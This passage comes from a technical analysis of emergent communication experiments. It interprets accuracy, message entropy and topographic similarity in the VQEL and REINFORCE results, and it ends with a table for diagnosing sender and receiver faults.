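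Each test object in Objects is therefore most likely its own concept, although broader concepts, such as pairs of attributes, remain possible. If each object is its own concept, VQEL's entropy of 0.12 is unimpressive, because a code that assigns messages at random has an entropy of about 0.10 bits with 1,000 items. The accuracy is much stronger evidence. The receiver picked the right object 85 per cent of the time even though it had never seen the test objects, and it could not have done this if the messages had been random.

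The same interpretation does not fit the picture results. The dSprites test set should contain about 73,700 pictures, and 10,000 messages cannot distinguish them all. If each picture were a concept, at least 2.9 bits (2.0 nats) of uncertainty would remain, but the self-trained sender has a reported entropy of 0.40. For CelebA, the minimum would be 1.0 bits (0.7 nats), but reported values are as low as 0.53. Either the concepts were broader than single pictures or the entropy was calculated from a smaller sample.

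Without these details, nobody can tell whether the code for Objects (0.12) is less ambiguous than the one for dSprites (0.40). The values also cannot give a firm limit on the accuracy of the best possible receiver. Comparisons within one dataset are safer if the experimenters treated every method alike. But VQEL's senders had more messages than the others, so the bias from small samples may account for part of their advantage.

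### Ambiguous messages or a poor reader

A low entropy with imperfect accuracy is puzzling only if one expects the receiver to understand everything the sender writes. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separate the two possible sources of error. In their game, the receiver reconstructs the object by giving each possible object a probability. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right object. They prove that

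loss = H(X|M) + the receiver's average distance from the ideal reader.

X is the object, so the first term is H(C|M) with each object treated as a concept. The ideal reader knows exactly how likely the sender is to write each message for each object. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the receiver gives the same probabilities as the ideal reader and grows as their probabilities move further apart.

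Two receivers from the toy example show why the split is useful. A receiver that interprets Code 3 correctly gives the right object a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit, and all of it comes from the messages. A receiver of Code 1 that always gives the right object and one wrong object a probability of 1/2 each also has a loss of 1 bit, but all of it comes from the receiver.

To find out which source matters in practice, Rita and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes. The first term quickly fell to almost zero for both training and new objects. The second term kept falling for training objects but rose for new ones. The senders had developed unambiguous codes that the receivers could not read outside the training data.

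The receiver's overfitting also made the code worse. In one remedy, the experimenters replaced the receiver with an untrained one after every update to the sender, and stopped training each new receiver before it overfitted. Accuracy on new objects, averaged over the attributes, rose from 58 to 95 per cent, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. In games with photographs, the same remedy improved accuracy, but topographic similarity did not rise with it.

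They measured the two terms with a probe listener, a new receiver that learns from a frozen sender. An experimenter can use such receivers to locate a fault:

1. Train one new receiver on the messages for all items, including the test items. If it fails, the messages are probably ambiguous, although the network may also have had trouble learning them.
2. Train another on the training items only, then test it on the rest. If it fails where the first succeeded, the code is hard to extend to new items.
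3. Compare both with the original receiver. If they succeed where it fails, the original receiver is at fault.

VQEL's results on Objects suggest that both the messages and the receivers' reading of them limited accuracy. Suppose again that each of the 1,000 test objects is a concept and always gets the same message. The agents without self-play had an entropy of 2.64, so a receiver that knew their code would find the target among 100 candidates at least 63 per cent of the time if the unit is bits, or 46 per cent if it is nats. The actual receivers found it 28 per cent of the time. With the self-trained sender, a receiver that knew the code would succeed at least about 97 per cent of the time in either unit, but a new receiver succeeded only 85 per cent of the time.

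These minimums apply to a receiver that has memorised the messages for the test objects, which the actual receivers could not do. Training a probe listener on all the objects would check the calculation without assuming anything about how the paper computed its entropy.

### Higher accuracy with higher entropy

On CelebA, the most accurate of three methods did not have the least ambiguous messages.

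| Training | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | H(C\|M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 93% | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| VQEL, sender practises alone first | 91% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| VQEL without self-play | 87% | 0.13 | 0.74 |

Samiei and colleagues suggest that VQEL helped less here because the agents used a pretrained, frozen image-recognition network. That may explain why self-play did not lead to higher accuracy, but not why REINFORCE did better with more ambiguous messages.

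The random choice of candidates could explain this. If a message covers two of 20,000 faces, the second face appears among 99 random distractors in only about one round in 200. Such ambiguity raises the entropy but hardly affects accuracy, so a slightly better receiver can make up for it. The REINFORCE receiver also trained with its sender for twice as many passes as VQEL's receiver did. Finally, the concepts may not match the features the receiver used to tell faces apart.

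More candidates would expose more of the ambiguity. The paper reports that as the number of candidates grew, VQEL's accuracy generally fell less than the other methods' accuracy, as expected if its messages were less ambiguous. Training new receivers for both senders, with the same number of passes, would show how much of the two-point gap comes from the receivers. The gap may also be partly due to chance, since each accuracy has a standard deviation of about one point.

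### Good generalisation with almost no measured structure

The ShapeWorld test uses only new combinations of colour and shape, so success should require a code that carries over to them. VQEL's agents reached 91 per cent, but their topographic similarity was only 0.05.

The messages had some regularities. When the shape was blue, for example, one symbol appeared in the second position about 40 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent if all symbols were equally likely. When the shape was a rectangle, one symbol appeared in the first position about 35 per cent of the time. Samiei and colleagues describe the code as partially disentangled, which seems fair, although these symbols are far from words for "blue" and "rectangle".

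The analyst's description of the pictures may also have lowered the score. ShapeWorld has few colours and shapes, so many of the 100 candidates must have shared both with the target. To succeed as often as they did, the agents must have conveyed something else, such as position or size. If the analyst's description leaves this out, a message that conveys it looks irregular.

An analyst could look for the missing structure with the algorithm from *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*. It counts how often each string of symbols occurs with each set of attributes and selects the pair with the highest mutual information. It then removes that pair from the messages and repeats. In one game, this produced a dictionary in which symbol 32 meant "circle" and the string 3, 6 meant "not gray". The method works less well with few messages or non-compositional codes, so an empty dictionary would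 not prove that a code has no rules.

### A table for diagnosis

In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to a measured baseline, such as guessing for accuracy, shuffled data for entropy, and an untrained sender for topographic similarity. Several of the patterns can occur together.

| Pattern | Example | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, low H(C\|M), high topographic similarity | Code 1 | A regular code for the attributes in the analysis | Try held-out combinations and unfamiliar partners |
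| High accuracy, low H(C\|M), low topographic similarity | Code 2; VQEL on ShapeWorld | Arbitrary messages, rules that depend on context, or attributes missing from the analysis | Add attributes, look for a dictionary, and test a new receiver on held-out items |
| High accuracy with easy distractors, high H(C\|M), moderate topographic similarity | Code 3 | Messages that leave out an attribute | Use distractors that differ in one attribute |
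| High accuracy, low H(C\|M), high H(M\|C) | Code 4 | Synonyms, or information that the analyst did not label | Show the sender the same input many times, then try finer concepts |
| High accuracy, high H(C\|M), very few messages | The sender that ranks the candidates | Messages that depend on the distractors or on low-level properties | Keep the target and change the distractor, then test on noise |
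| Low accuracy, low H(C\|M) | Agent X with its own copy | A receiver that misreads the code, or too few recorded rounds | Shuffle the concepts, then train a new receiver |
| Low accuracy, high H(C\|M), full vocabulary | VQEL on Objects without self-play | Many items with the same message, perhaps with a poor receiver as well | Count the distinct messages, then train a new receiver on all items |
| Accuracy changes, the other three measures do not | VQEL with a frozen sender | A different receiver | Compare several receivers with the same sender |
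| One code has both higher accuracy and higher H(C\|M) than another | REINFORCE and VQEL on CelebA | A better receiver, or ambiguity that the candidates rarely expose | Add candidates, then train new receivers for both senders |
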